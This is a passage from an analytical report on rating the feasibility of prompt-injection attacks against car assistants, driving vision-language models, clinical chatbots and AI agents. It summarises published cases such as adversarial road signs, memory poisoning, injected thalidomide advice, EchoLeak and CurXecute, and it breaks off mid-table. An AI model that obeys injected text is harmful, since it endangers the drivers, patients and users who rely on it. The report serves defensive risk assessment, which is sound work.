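A poison path is the route harmful text takes to the victim, and a trigger path is whatever makes the victim process it. A message with hidden instructions can sit in an inbox for weeks until the driver asks the assistant to read it. Stappen and colleagues point to the same two-part structure in EchoLeak and CurXecute, flaws in an office assistant and a programming tool. They treat the trigger path as a smaller attack inside the main one because the attacker may have to get someone to act.

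Attackers can also reach an in-car assistant through partner services. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol lets the assistant exchange messages with other companies' agents, such as one that takes restaurant bookings. The protocol authenticates the sender but leaves the receiving agent to check the content, and it does not mark whether an instruction came from a person or another agent. An attacker who takes over a genuine partner can therefore send instructions that pass the identity check.

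### One path through the cost formula

AgentHeLLM ranks attack paths by cost, which is the sum of the costs of their steps:

Cost(step) = Cost(push) + Cost(activation) + Cost(consumption)

The push moves the harmful text forward, for example by sending a message. Activation opens a conversation if the attacker needs one and none is open. Consumption makes the assistant read the text if it is in a datasource. If the assistant monitors that datasource automatically, consumption counts as 1. If not, the software looks for the shortest chain of actions that would make the assistant read the text, and each action counts as 1.

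Suppose an attacker wants to frighten a driver with a false engine warning, and each push counts as 1. The attacker sends a message with hidden instructions to an inbox the assistant doesn't monitor, then phones the driver to ask about it (1). The driver asks the assistant to read the message aloud (1). The assistant follows the instructions and announces that the engine is about to fail.

| Step | Push | Activation | Consumption | Cost |
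|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker puts the message in the inbox | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| The assistant gives the driver the false warning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The path scores 4. If the assistant monitored the inbox, consumption would score 1 instead of 2, and the path would score 3. A compromised booking service could produce the same warning with a score of 2 while it has a conversation open with the assistant, because the attack then needs only the service's reply and the warning itself. If no conversation is open, the attacker must first contact the driver and get the driver to request a booking, and these two actions raise the score back to 4.

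Unlike the attack-potential table, the formula counts what other people must do before the attack works, but it measures only the number of actions, not the effort they take. Stappen and colleagues acknowledge that it treats every link as equally exploitable, although injections are harder against a well-guarded assistant. Sending a message and persuading a driver over the phone each count as 1. The formula leaves out the work of breaking into the booking service, because the path starts with the service already under the attacker's control. A path with a total of 2 therefore has fewer steps than one with a total of 4, but it may be much harder.

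The method also assumes that no new agents join the system while it runs, and its developers have not tested it on production systems. They treat automatic reading inconsistently. Their formula gives it a cost of 1, but their list of limitations excludes cases where the victim reads the text without a separate trigger, such as during regular checks for new email.

An attacker can also plant text in the assistant's memory for the assistant to use later. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (2025) describes a test of what happens after such text is planted, using the language model Llama 3.1. One agent interpreted the driver's wishes, another turned them into a target speed, and a final check rejected physically unsafe speeds. A single false memory entry lowered the target speeds in eight scenarios from 80–90 km/h to 30–60 km/h. The final check approved the lower speeds because they were within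 its limits. The test did not measure how hard it would be to plant the entry.

### Three attacks under the standard's three methods

The ratings below are this report's own calculations for hypothetical attacks, based on the point table in ISO/SAE 21434 and the CVSS v3.1 weights for an unchanged scope. Stappen and colleagues do not rate attacks under ISO/SAE 21434.

| Attack | Attack potential | Attack vector | CVSS exploitability |
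|---|---|---|---|
| An occupant speaks a jailbreak | 4 points, High | Physical, Very low | 0.91, Very low |
| The driver asks to hear a planted message | 5 points, High | Network, High | 2.84, Medium |
| A partner service, already compromised, sends a reply | 5 points, High | Network, High | 2.07, Medium |
| The same reply, with the break-in included | 14 points, Medium | Network, High | 1.18, Low |

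A passenger can attack the assistant by repeating a published jailbreak. This takes a layman less than a day, using public knowledge and no equipment. The attack scores points only for window of opportunity (moderate, 4), because the attacker has to be in the car. The attack-vector rating depends only on that requirement. If the engineer classes being in the car as physical access, the attack-vector method and CVSS both rate the attack "very low".

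The message attack depends on an assistant that reads messages aloud, a feature BMW Group's announcement does not mention. The attacker spends a few days on the wording (1), is proficient with such assistants (3), and must wait until the driver asks to hear the message (an easy window, 1). If the attacker also needed a similar car to practise on, and the engineer counted it as specialised equipment (4), the sum would be 9 and the level would still be "high". Because the attack requires the driver's request, the CVSS score drops to 2.84, or "medium".

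An attack through the partner service's reply gets the same 5 points if the attacker already controls the service. Under CVSS, it also requires the partner's right to talk to the assistant, which counts here as low privileges, and a driver who asks for a booking. But an attack path begins with the attacker's first access, so a full rating should include the break-in. If the break-in takes an expert (6) up to a month (4) and requires restricted information about the service (3), the sum with the easy window (1) is 14, the lowest value for "medium". Under CVSS, an engineer could rate the complexity as high because the attacker must first break into another company, which lowers the score to 1.18.

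With the break-in included, this plain-language attack no longer rates "high", the top level, by attack potential. The points that lower its rating come from conventional hacking, and the injected text adds very few. If the break-in took a week instead of a month, the sum would be 11 and the attack would rate "high" again.

### What the disagreement reflects

The spoken jailbreak is the easiest of these attacks when rated by attack potential and the hardest when rated by CVSS. If its impact were severe, its risk value in the standard's example matrix would be 5 with a "high" feasibility rating and 2 with a "very low" one. An engineer could therefore move it from the top of the list to near the bottom just by changing the rating method.

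Part of this difference reflects real difficulty. Someone on another continent can send messages to thousands of drivers, but has to get into a car to speak in it. A passenger or someone who has rented the car already has access, and can also hear the assistant's answer and try again. "Very low" is therefore a reasonable rating for an attack by a stranger but a misleading one for an attack by an occupant. The attack-potential method also gives both attacks the same rating, "high", although a stranger with a difficult window of opportunity would score 10 points and a passenger 4.

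Some of the difference comes only from how an engineer reads the word "physical". In CVSS, the word applies only to attackers who must touch or manipulate the vulnerable device, and a passenger only has to speak. TTVMA rated even the diagnostic port inside the car as local access. If speech in the cabin also counts as local, the jailbreak's rating by attack vector rises from "very low" to "low", and its CVSS score rises from 0.91 to 2.52, which is "medium".

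The message attack's drop to "medium" also has little to do with the attacker's effort. Drivers use a voice assistant for messages so that they can keep their eyes on the road, and they may ask to hear them several times a day. Unlike the six-factor scale from the calendar study, CVSS v3.1 does not account for how common the request is. If the assistant read new messages aloud without a request, the CVSS score would return to 3.89 and the level to "high". The attack would then be somewhat more reliable, because it would no longer depend on the driver, but it would take the attacker the same amount of work.

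The attack-vector method also saturates, since sending one message and breaking into a company both rate "high". For a car assistant, it shows little more than whether the attacker is inside or outside the car.

An engineer can avoid some of these distortions by naming the attacker before choosing the scores. A passenger who gets the assistant to reveal the owner's stored addresses and a thief who does the same are following different attack paths, even if both speak the same sentence. Recording the reason for each rating also helps, because a "very low" based only on physical access doesn't show how well the assistant resists what the attacker says.

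To find out which method ranks the attacks correctly, engineers would need to try them on production assistants and record how often each succeeds. The closest published measurements are for the models that decide how the car drives.

### Written text that steers driving models

Some developers now use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and text into driving decisions. *SafeDriveVLA* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Li Auto has delivered such a model to customers' cars and that NVIDIA is bringing its Alpamayo model to production in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. A driving model has to read road signs, so an attacker can try to influence it by putting up a sign, which is an indirect prompt injection through the camera.

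In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested such signs on DriveLM, a research system that answers questions about images from six cameras and then chooses an action. They ran it with GPT-4o and with InternVL, a smaller open model. The attacker can question the model and knows its system prompt, but cannot see its internal workings. A search program tried different phrases, letter colours and background colours until it found a sign that worked across several images of a scene. The researchers then tested the signs on images not used in the search, and counted a success whenever the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

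They also printed signs meant to make the model tell a small robot car to drive on. A second robot blocked the car's path, so the correct command was to stop.

| Test | Model | Without a sign | With a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| New driving images | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| New driving images | InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% |
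| Robot car, sign beside the path | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Robot car, sign beside the path | InternVL | 17.4% | 42.1% |

Even without a sign, InternVL gave the attacker's answer on a third of the driving images, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points to that rate. GPT-4o reads text better, and Burbano and colleagues think this is why it was easier to mislead. In one robot test, it recognised that moving forward could cause a collision, but then took the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed.

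Both the wording and the colours of the sign affected the success rate. When the goal was to make GPT-4o drive on, signs with plain colours succeeded 66.2% of the time, signs from the full search over words and colours 84.2%, and a random phrase with optimised colours 58.3%. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so people nearby may not understand a sign that affects the model.

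As with the published hardware attack, developing a sign and copying it can receive different scores. Suppose an expert (6 points) takes up to a month (4) to develop a sign, knows the system prompt (restricted, 3) and has an easy window to display it (1). The total is 14, which makes the feasibility "medium". Someone who prints a copy needs only the window, so the total is 1 and the feasibility is "high". Copying is a realistic threat because the signs still worked on images that the search had not used.

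The attack-potential score doesn't measure how often an attack succeeds. Printing a sign and placing it beside the path takes the same effort whichever model is in the car, so the score is the same for both models. But the sign succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-4o as against InternVL.

In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) found that models followed written text much less often. They tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mainly on image editing and household robot tasks, with driving only as a case study. They placed plain white text in the corner of each image. Most models could read more than 80% of these texts, but the text often didn't affect their plans. In one comparison without defences, misleading text succeeded in 0% to 11.5% of cases, depending on the model.

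Burbano and colleagues asked the model what the vehicle should do, and the sign contained an answer. Chang and colleagues instead gave the model a user's instruction that the text contradicted, and most models followed the instruction. A car following a planned route may be closer to the second case. Wording also mattered. For an image-editing agent based on GPT-4o, the average attack success rate rose from 7.8% with plain text to 28.7% with the best combination of persuasive techniques, then fell to 4.7% when the researchers added more techniques.

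A car has to obey a genuine sign that closes a road, so it can't ignore all written text. Chang and colleagues propose using one model to extract the instructions in a scene and another to judge whether to follow them. In their tests, this method preserved more than 95% of the helpful instructions and reduced the success rate of misleading ones to about 3%.

Other attackers have altered the camera images directly. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 54 teams tried to make driving models answer questions wrongly. In the final phase, one of the two models was hidden from the teams. Text inserted into the images remained effective, and the winning team combined scattered characters with local blurring. The scoring formula also rewarded teams for changing the images as little as possible, so the top score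 of 76.63 is not a success rate. On the road, editing images this way would normally require a conventional break-in to reach the camera feed, which is much harder than putting up a sign.

A sign can also delay a decision without changing it. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, looked for readable text that makes a model reason at length. They started with sentences that posed calculations, moral conflicts and similar problems, and a program recombined the most effective parts. To save time, it scored most candidates from the first 32 tokens of the model's answer. On 3,000 new road images and three models, all the selected texts caused delays. The strongest made a model take 6.96 times as long as usual, and printed text made a model take up to 4.74 times as long. If a decision normally took one second, a car at 50 km/h would travel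 14 metres before making it, and about 97 metres at the longest delay.

The spoken attack becomes more serious when the driving model also takes instructions from the people in the car. Xie and colleagues tested this in simulation with instructions that would be harmless elsewhere but were dangerous at that moment, such as a turn into traffic. An occupant can carry out this attack without a jailbreak, by making an ordinary request at the wrong time. Over 150 routes, the best version of SimLingo, an existing model, had 60 collisions. Their own model, which first decides whether to follow, delay or override the instruction, had 38. They also measured how well the models follow safe instructions, because a model that ignored every instruction would appear secure. In their simulation of continuous driving, SimLingo completed none of the lane changes it was told to make.

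Even text with no harmful meaning can disturb a driving model. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) scrambled words, changed capital letters and added spelling errors in the text commands for NVIDIA's Alpamayo models. In 50 simulated drives, a single random corruption each time the model ran changed the car's path in up to 72% of cases and the model's stated reasoning in up to 62%. A change counted only if it was sustained and went beyond what the model showed with clean text. It did not have to cause a crash, but collisions and departures from the road also increased.

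Random errors take no skill to produce, but the attacker in this study can alter the digital text before it reaches the model. Gaining that access could take most of the effort, and a rating based only on the words would not account for that effort. Speech recognition can introduce similar errors when the cabin is noisy or the driver has an unfamiliar accent. Teymoorianfard and colleagues found that a simple rule-based filter on the text removed much of the problem.

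## Clinical assistants

A rating based only on the injected words leaves out whatever the attacker did to get them to the model. To reach a hospital's assistant, an attacker could steal a doctor's login or infect a computer. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, by Nagaraja and Bahsi, scores the whole attack path using the CVSS exploitability sub-score. Nagaraja and Bahsi were responding to an earlier study by two other researchers, Bahar and Wazan, who had found that CVSS scores vary too little when engineers score attacks on language models one at a time. They argue that scoring complete paths restores the differences between scores.

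The example is a design for a healthcare assistant, not a working product. Patients and clinicians type questions into a web application. A program called the orchestrator plans each task, fetches health records, calls outside services such as translators and medical knowledge bases, and passes the material to a language model, which writes the answer. An attacker might want to interfere with treatment, obtain patients' records, or block access to those records when people need them.

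### Attack-defence trees

An attack-defence tree is a diagram of the ways an attacker can reach one goal. The goal is at the top, and the branches below divide it into smaller steps. Some steps are alternatives, some must all succeed, and some must succeed in a particular order. Engineers attach each defence to the step it makes harder.

Nagaraja and Bahsi draw one tree for each of the three goals and divide most branches into preconditions and execution. For a prompt injection, the precondition is control over what reaches the model, and the execution is the injection itself.

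There is no finished product to test, so they score each step by copying the CVSS values of a published flaw that resembles it. If several flaws fit, they use the easiest one to exploit. If none fits, they adapt the values of a similar flaw. This is a reasonable way to start early in a design, but the scores are based on weaknesses in other products and give little evidence of how well this assistant would resist an attack.

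They combine the scores as follows:

| Relation between steps | Combined score | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | Highest score | The attacker picks the easiest option |
| All required | Lowest score | The hardest step sets the difficulty |
| Preconditions, then execution | Lower of the two | The attacker has to get through both |

A further rule concerns attack complexity. If most of the preconditions have low complexity, the execution step gets low complexity too. Otherwise it gets high complexity, even if the numbers are equal. For a branch with alternative preconditions, the whole calculation is:

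E(path) = min(highest precondition score, execution score with the majority's complexity)

A cautious analyst would break ties by choosing low complexity, because high complexity lowers the exploitability score and makes the attack look harder. Nagaraja and Bahsi choose high complexity and call their rule conservative.

### The prompt-injection branch

The tree for interfering with treatment lists five ways to gain control over the prompts, all of them over a network:

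| Precondition | Complexity | Privileges | User interaction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware on a user's computer | Low | None | None | 3.89 |
| Stolen login | Low | Low | None | 2.84 |
| Authorised user with bad intentions | Low | Low | None | 2.84 |
| Interception of the web session | High | None | None | 2.22 |
| Stolen access key for the software | Low | Low | Required | 2.07 |

These are alternatives, so the preconditions together score 3.89. Four of the five have low complexity, so the execution step is also rated as low complexity. The attacker can inject instructions directly or indirectly, and both options are rated as requiring network access, no privileges and no user interaction. The car dealer's chatbot has the same ratings, including low complexity, so the execution step scores 3.89. The preconditions have the same score, so the path also scores 3.89.

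Nagaraja and Bahsi then add the impact to get a CVSS base score, the overall severity from 0 to 10. CVSS has separate ratings for damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a "high" rating counts as 0.56. They rate only integrity as high for this goal, because the attacker changes medical advice. The impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or 3.60. Adding this to 3.89 gives 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5 under CVSS, a "high" severity.

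The result depends on the malware row, since no other precondition scores above 2.84. Malware often gets onto a clinician's computer because someone opens a file. If an engineer counted that as user interaction, the scores for the row and the whole path would both drop to 2.84, and the base score would be 6.5 ("medium").

### Why most branches score 7.5

Of the 15 branches in the three trees, 13 have a base score of 7.5. The exceptions are intercepting the web session (5.9) and flooding the model with prompts (6.5). The published flaw used to represent flooding had no official CVSS v3.1 score, so Nagaraja and Bahsi derived its values themselves.

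All 13 branches have a base score of 7.5 out of 10, even though their exploitability, the part of the score that measures feasibility, is 3.89, the highest value the formula allows. The base score is no higher because every goal is rated high for one kind of damage and none for the other two. This adds 3.60 whether the goal is dangerous medical advice, a leaked record or an outage. If an engineer decided that an injection seriously damaged both confidentiality and integrity, the base score would be 9.1.

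The rules for combining scores make this result likely. A group of alternatives gets the top score if any one of them has it, so a longer list is more likely to get it. If each option independently had a one-in-three chance of the top score of 3.89, a list of five would reach it 87% of the time. An engineer who thinks of more ways to attack the system will therefore tend to produce higher scores.

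Taking the minimum can lower a path's score only if every option at some stage is below the top score. It also doesn't add up the attacker's effort, so a path with ten steps that each score 3.89 gets 3.89, the same as a path with two. In the attack-potential method, elapsed time covers the whole attack. Two five-day steps would score 1 point each on their own, but together they take ten days, which scores 4.

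The majority rule can even lower a path's score when a system has more weaknesses. If an engineer found three more ways to control the prompts, all of them complex, the branch would have four preconditions with low complexity and four with high. The tie would make the execution step count as complex and lower the path's score from 3.89 to 2.22. The attacker could still use the same malware, so the attack would be no harder.

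CVSS has no metric for some of the conditions an attack depends on. One branch covers attackers who question the model until it reveals patient data it memorised in training. This works only if the model has memorised such data, so Nagaraja and Bahsi assume that it has when they define the scenario. Under that assumption, the branch scores 3.89.

In reply to the concern that their scores lack resolution, they say similar scores are to be expected because they chose systems that attackers can reach over a network, assumed no defences, and selected goals with serious consequences. They also argue that the trees show where each problem lies. Prompt injection and interference with the orchestrator both score 7.5, but the tree for prompt injection points to users' computers and weak safeguards on prompts, while interference depends on how the orchestrator checks its tasks and keeps data separate.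 In their view, the change in a score after engineers add defences matters more than its absolute value.

An engineer can use a tree to choose a defence without any scores. But the scores were supposed to rank the paths, and 13 of them rank equally before treatment. Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge that CVSS v3.1 gives similar values to different attacks on language models, and suggest repeating the analysis with version 4.0.

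### How far defences separate the scores

Nagaraja and Bahsi model a defence as a change to one or more CVSS values. They work through two branches in detail, prompt injection and orchestration errors, in which an attacker might insert an unauthorised task or tamper with the orchestrator's memory.

| Defences | Prompt injection | Orchestration errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Major preconditions only | 2.84 | 2.84 |
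| All preconditions | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| Execution only | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| All preconditions and execution | 1.62 | 1.62 |

The hospital hardens all five preconditions for prompt injection by requiring a second login factor and short sessions, tying each session to a known device, limiting what each user and access key can do, and strengthening encryption. The preconditions then score between 0.71 and 1.62. Three of them now have high complexity, which lowers the execution score to 2.22. The path scores 1.62 because the highest precondition score is lower than the execution score.

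Guardrails on the execution step include converting unusual text to a standard form, marking off untrusted input, and filtering attempts to override instructions. Any one of these raises the complexity rating from low to high, which lowers the score to 2.22. Because complexity has only two levels, even the simplest guardrail gets the full reduction, and adding more doesn't lower the score further. A filter that stops a tenth of injections would receive the same score as one that stops nearly all of them. Prompt monitoring doesn't affect the score, because it detects attacks instead of making them harder to carry out.

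Human approval of important actions has the highest cost level, 4 out of 4. When the hospital has already hardened all the preconditions, adding human approval leaves the score at 1.62. Nagaraja and Bahsi see this as useful because it can keep engineers from paying for defences that no longer reduce exploitability. However, an attacker who gets past the hardened logins still has to get a harmful recommendation past a person, and the score doesn't reflect this because the minimum counts only the harder stage.

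The scores distinguish a defended system from an undefended one, as the second set of ratings for Google's Gemini did, but they are much less able to distinguish one attack from another. The two branches in the table differ in only one row, where the hospital defends only the execution step.

The majority rule also overstates the protection some defences provide. Suppose the hospital only shortens login sessions and installs software that makes malware less reliable. Three of the five preconditions now have high complexity, so the execution step becomes complex and the path drops to 2.22, the same score as with prompt guardrails. But neither measure affects an authorised user with bad intentions, who can type the same injection as before.

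### Does the attacker need to compromise a channel?

If any patient can use a chatbot without logging in, an attacker doesn't have to compromise anything before typing an injection. The attack path consists only of the execution step, and its score is 3.89, the same as the tree's. Hardening all five preconditions would reduce the tree's score to 1.62 but wouldn't change the chatbot's. Guardrails would lower the chatbot's score to 2.22, and adding human approval would lower it further to 1.62.

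If patients need an account, the attacker matches the tree's authorised user, who scores 2.84. As a defence, Nagaraja and Bahsi propose limiting each account to the functions its owner needs. They score this as if the attacker required administrator privileges, which lowers the precondition score to 1.23. That makes sense for functions reserved for staff, but a patient doesn't need administrator privileges to send the assistant a message.

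A patient who manipulates their own conversation may harm only themselves, unless the assistant can access other people's records or take actions such as issuing a prescription. An attacker who wants to change another patient's advice has to get text into that patient's conversation or into something the assistant reads. The compromised-channel precondition applies when the attacker does this by intercepting messages or stealing a login.

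It fits less well when the attacker hides instructions in a document. Suppose someone sends a clinic a referral letter with hidden text, and a doctor asks the assistant to summarise it. The letter arrives through the normal channel, without anyone stealing a login or intercepting a message. Like the planted message in the car, this attack scores 2.84 under CVSS because it depends on a user's request. It would score 3.89 if the assistant summarised incoming letters automatically.

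The tree places all indirect injections after the compromise of the prompt channel, but the letter attack doesn't require that step. Other indirect attacks in the tree do involve a break-in, such as tampering with a translation service or a medical knowledge base. Most of the effort in those attacks may be conventional hacking, as with the compromised booking service in the car example. Giving the letter and the knowledge base separate branches would make the scores more accurate.

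### Injections in simulated consultations

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, measured how often an injection works once the attacker controls the channel. They simulated patients who described a complaint, asked for treatment, and then asked whether the treatment was safe. When the patient asked for treatment, the researchers' software added hidden instructions to the message. They counted an injection as successful if the model's next answer recommended the unsafe treatment.

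They wrote 12 scenarios and ran each one on three models, three times per model with the injection and three times without it, for a total of 108 attacks and 108 controls. In seven scenarios, the hidden instructions used details of the patient's condition to promote red ginseng or the opioid oxycodone. In the other five, the instructions cited invented studies or guidelines to justify more dangerous advice, such as treating nausea in pregnancy with thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects.

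| Model | Unsafe advice after the injection | Unsafe advice two turns later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |

Overall, 94.4% of attacks succeeded, and the models gave the unsafe advice in 3.7% of the controls. The paper reports success in 33 of 36 attacks with extremely high potential harm and 42 of 45 with high potential harm. These two results appear to be swapped, because the list of scenarios has five in the extremely high category (45 attacks) and four in the high category (36 attacks). If so, the success rate for the most dangerous advice would be 93.3% instead of 91.7%.

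All these attacks would receive the same CVSS exploitability score, but the models responded to them differently. Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts, while the other two models recommended it in all six of theirs. The type of advice also affected how long the manipulation lasted. Ginseng recommendations persisted two turns later in 91% of cases, compared with 50% for opioid recommendations.

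In October 2025 Lee and colleagues tested the thalidomide scenario on three larger models, attacking each five times. This time, code in the patient's browser added the instructions to the first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide every time, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so four times out of five. None did so without the injection. Five successes in five attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as about 48%, at the 95% confidence level. The researchers changed the attack between the two experiments, so the results don't show that Claude 4.5 Sonnet is easier to manipulate than Claude 3 Haiku. Developers have since released newer versions of all these models.

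These success rates apply only once an attacker can change a patient's messages. Lee and colleagues suggest that a malicious browser extension could do this, but they did not measure how hard it would be to get patients to install one. They also tested the models without a clinician who could have caught the bad advice.

An engineer rating the whole path would have to include the extension. Suppose a proficient attacker (3 points) takes up to a month to build and distribute it (4) and then waits for a patient who has installed it to consult the chatbot (an easy window, 1). The total is 8, so the feasibility is still "high" by attack potential. Under CVSS, the score falls to 2.84 because the patient must participate, which would be "medium" on the vehicle standard's bands.

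An attacker whose code can rewrite a patient's question before it leaves the browser might not need the injection, because the code could probably also rewrite the answer on the screen. Injection is more useful to an attacker who can influence only what the model reads, as with the referral letter. Lee and colleagues warn about attacks through health records and patients' documents but did not test any.

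A direct attack needs much less preparation. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* notes that Reddit users have written prompts by hand that bypass the safeguards of commercial models, and anyone can copy these prompts. Fine-tuning attacks, which change a model by training it further, instead require access to the model or its training data.

### Exploitability in US medical-device guidance

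The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the security of medical devices, including software that meets the legal definition of a device. Its current guidance for manufacturers, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (3 February 2026), isn't binding, but US law requires companies to submit cybersecurity information when they seek clearance or approval for a device that can connect to the internet.

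The FDA defines exploitability as the "feasibility or ease and technical means" by which a threat can exploit a vulnerability, so the term means much the same as attack feasibility. The agency says manufacturers cannot calculate the likelihood of a security incident from historical data or models, and asks them to assess exploitability instead. Unger and colleagues make a similar argument about vehicles.

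Before a device goes on sale, the manufacturer can assume the worst case and add suitable controls, or justify a lower rating. For a public clinical chatbot, assuming the worst case would give every plain-language attack the top rating. Rating them all the same does little harm here, because the manufacturer uses the rating to decide that controls are necessary, not to rank the attacks. Under a similar rule in medical software safety, engineers assume that the software will fail.

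A manufacturer that chooses a lower rating has to justify it for the whole life of the device. The FDA expects vulnerabilities to become easier to exploit over time. If a penetration tester, who attacks a system to find its weaknesses, can exploit a vulnerability before release, real attackers will probably get better at exploiting it later. A chatbot could become easier to attack as soon as someone publishes a working prompt. Updating the model could also make the chatbot easier or harder to attack, so a justification based on tests of one version might not hold for the next.

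The guidance also affects which preconditions a manufacturer should count. The FDA recommends treating hospital networks as hostile, with an attacker who can alter, drop and replay data, as an example of an assumption to state in a threat model. A manufacturer that follows this advice can't lower a rating on the grounds that an attacker would first have to get into the network. Properly implemented encryption would still stop that attacker from rewriting a patient's message in transit, but it would not stop the browser code that Lee and colleagues simulated, which changes the message before encryption.

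Lee and colleagues criticise US and European rules for not requiring resistance to deliberate attacks. The FDA guidance does apply its security objectives to devices that contain AI, and has a section on cybersecurity testing. It also asks manufacturers to submit the methods they used to score risks before and after adding controls. For a clinical chatbot, the submission could include how often a fixed set of injections succeeds with the guardrails on and off. This would be better evidence than a change in rated complexity from low to high.

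### Scoring a chatbot with MITRE's rubric

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, developed a set of questions for the FDA to help analysts apply CVSS to medical devices. In *Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices*, Coley and Chase (2019) explain that CVSS was designed for office computer systems and doesn't adequately reflect clinical settings or patient safety. The FDA has qualified the rubric as a tool that manufacturers can use when developing devices. It uses CVSS v3.0, which has the same exploitability weights as v3.1.

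Several of the rubric's rules raise the score of a plain-language attack. Analysts must ignore how hard it was to discover a flaw and work out how to exploit it, so days spent searching for a successful prompt don't count. They assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the device, including its program code, and can obtain any existing tool for the attack. When they don't know an answer, or more than one answer is valid, they must assume the worst case.

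These rules help decide whether trying different phrasings makes an attack complex. Under the rubric, complexity is low if the attacker can expect reliable success or can keep trying with minimal effort. It is high if the attacker has to repeat steps with an unpredictable chance of success, or defeat a built-in protection. An injection that gets past a guardrail once in 20 low-effort attempts could fit either description. The worst-case rule then favours low complexity and a score of 3.89. This also casts doubt on Nagaraja and Bahsi's reduction of the score to 2.22 for any guardrail, at least when attackers already know a prompt that defeats it.

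Under the rubric, four hypothetical attacks on a clinical chatbot would receive these scores, assuming network access, low complexity and an unchanged scope:

| Attack | Privileges | User interaction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visitor types an injection into a public chatbot | None | None | 3.89 |
| A patient with an account types the same injection | Low | None | 2.84 |
| A doctor asks for a summary of a letter with hidden text | None | Required | 2.84 |
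| A patient uploads that letter through an account, and the doctor asks for a summary | Low | Required | 2.07 |

The scores vary more than those of the 13 branches in the trees, but only because of the account and the doctor's request. These may be minor obstacles, since anyone can become a patient and the assistant's purpose is to write the summaries doctors ask for.

A changed scope can raise the scores further, and under the rubric the scope counts as changed when it is unknown whether it changes. The scope might change, for example, if a chatbot passes false instructions to a separate prescribing system. The score for a patient with an account would then rise from 2.84 to 3.11. Nagaraja and Bahsi keep the scope unchanged throughout. Changing it would raise the base score of their prompt-injection branch from 7.5 to 8.6.

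The rubric and the attack-defence trees also differ on where an attack begins. Coley and Chase tell analysts to score each flaw on its own, leaving out any earlier flaws the attacker exploited to reach it. For the attack through a browser extension, an analyst would score the injection as if the extension were already installed. The trees, like a TARA for a vehicle, would include the installation. The same injection can therefore have different scores under the two methods.

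Coley and Chase acknowledge that scoring each flaw in isolation is not ideal for systems with several independent components, and they leave open whether the rubric should do more. A clinical assistant with an orchestrator, a records system and outside services is one such system. They also note that CVSS doesn't count how many patients an attack could affect. A letter with hidden text might affect one consultation, while a poisoned knowledge base could affect every patient who uses the assistant. The rubric flags possible effects on patient safety so the manufacturer can analyse those hazards separately.

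US rules for these products may soon become more specific. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on topics including risk assessment. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper proposes to assess risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

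The two proposed criteria would separate a chatbot that explains a diagnosis from one that can order a drug, even if the same sentence manipulated both. Neither criterion measures how easy an attack is.

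## AI agents: published severity scores and scores designed for agents

Nagaraja and Bahsi used scores from other products because their clinical assistant was only a design. Many companies already use AI agents, assistants that can use tools such as an email account or a code editor. Researchers have found prompt-injection flaws in several of these agents, and some have official CVSS scores.

A publicly reported flaw can get a number in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list. The organisation that issues the number, often the vendor, usually adds a CVSS vector, a string that lists the flaw's rating on each metric. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, may then publish its own vector, so the same attack can have two different official feasibility ratings.

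### Seven vectors for four flaws

In the EchoLeak attack (CVE-2025-32711), an attacker sent an email with hidden instructions that made Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, leak the recipient's data. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025) calls it a "zero-click" attack that got around a content security policy, a rule about which outside addresses a page may contact. Microsoft released a fix in May 2025.

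CurXecute (CVE-2025-54135) was a vulnerability in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-54135 Detail* (2025), the agent needed the user's approval to edit certain settings files but not to create them. If a project had no settings file for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, an injection could make the agent create one that ran the attacker's commands. SC Media's *Cursor flaw risks RCE from prompt injections on MCP server, researchers say* reports that in Aim Security's demonstration, the injected text came through an MCP server for a service such as Slack.

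CVE-2024-5184 is a direct injection vulnerability in EmailGPT, an email service. A user can type a prompt that makes the service reveal its system prompt or follow other unwanted instructions. NVD's *CVE-2024-5184 Detail* (2024) states that anyone with access to the service can do this.

The most recent of the four, CVE-2026-24299, is a March 2026 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft's description doesn't mention prompts or how the attack arrives, but its wording is almost the same as for EchoLeak.

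| Flaw | Scored by | Attack vector | Complexity | Privileges | User interaction | Scope | Damage | Exploitability | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
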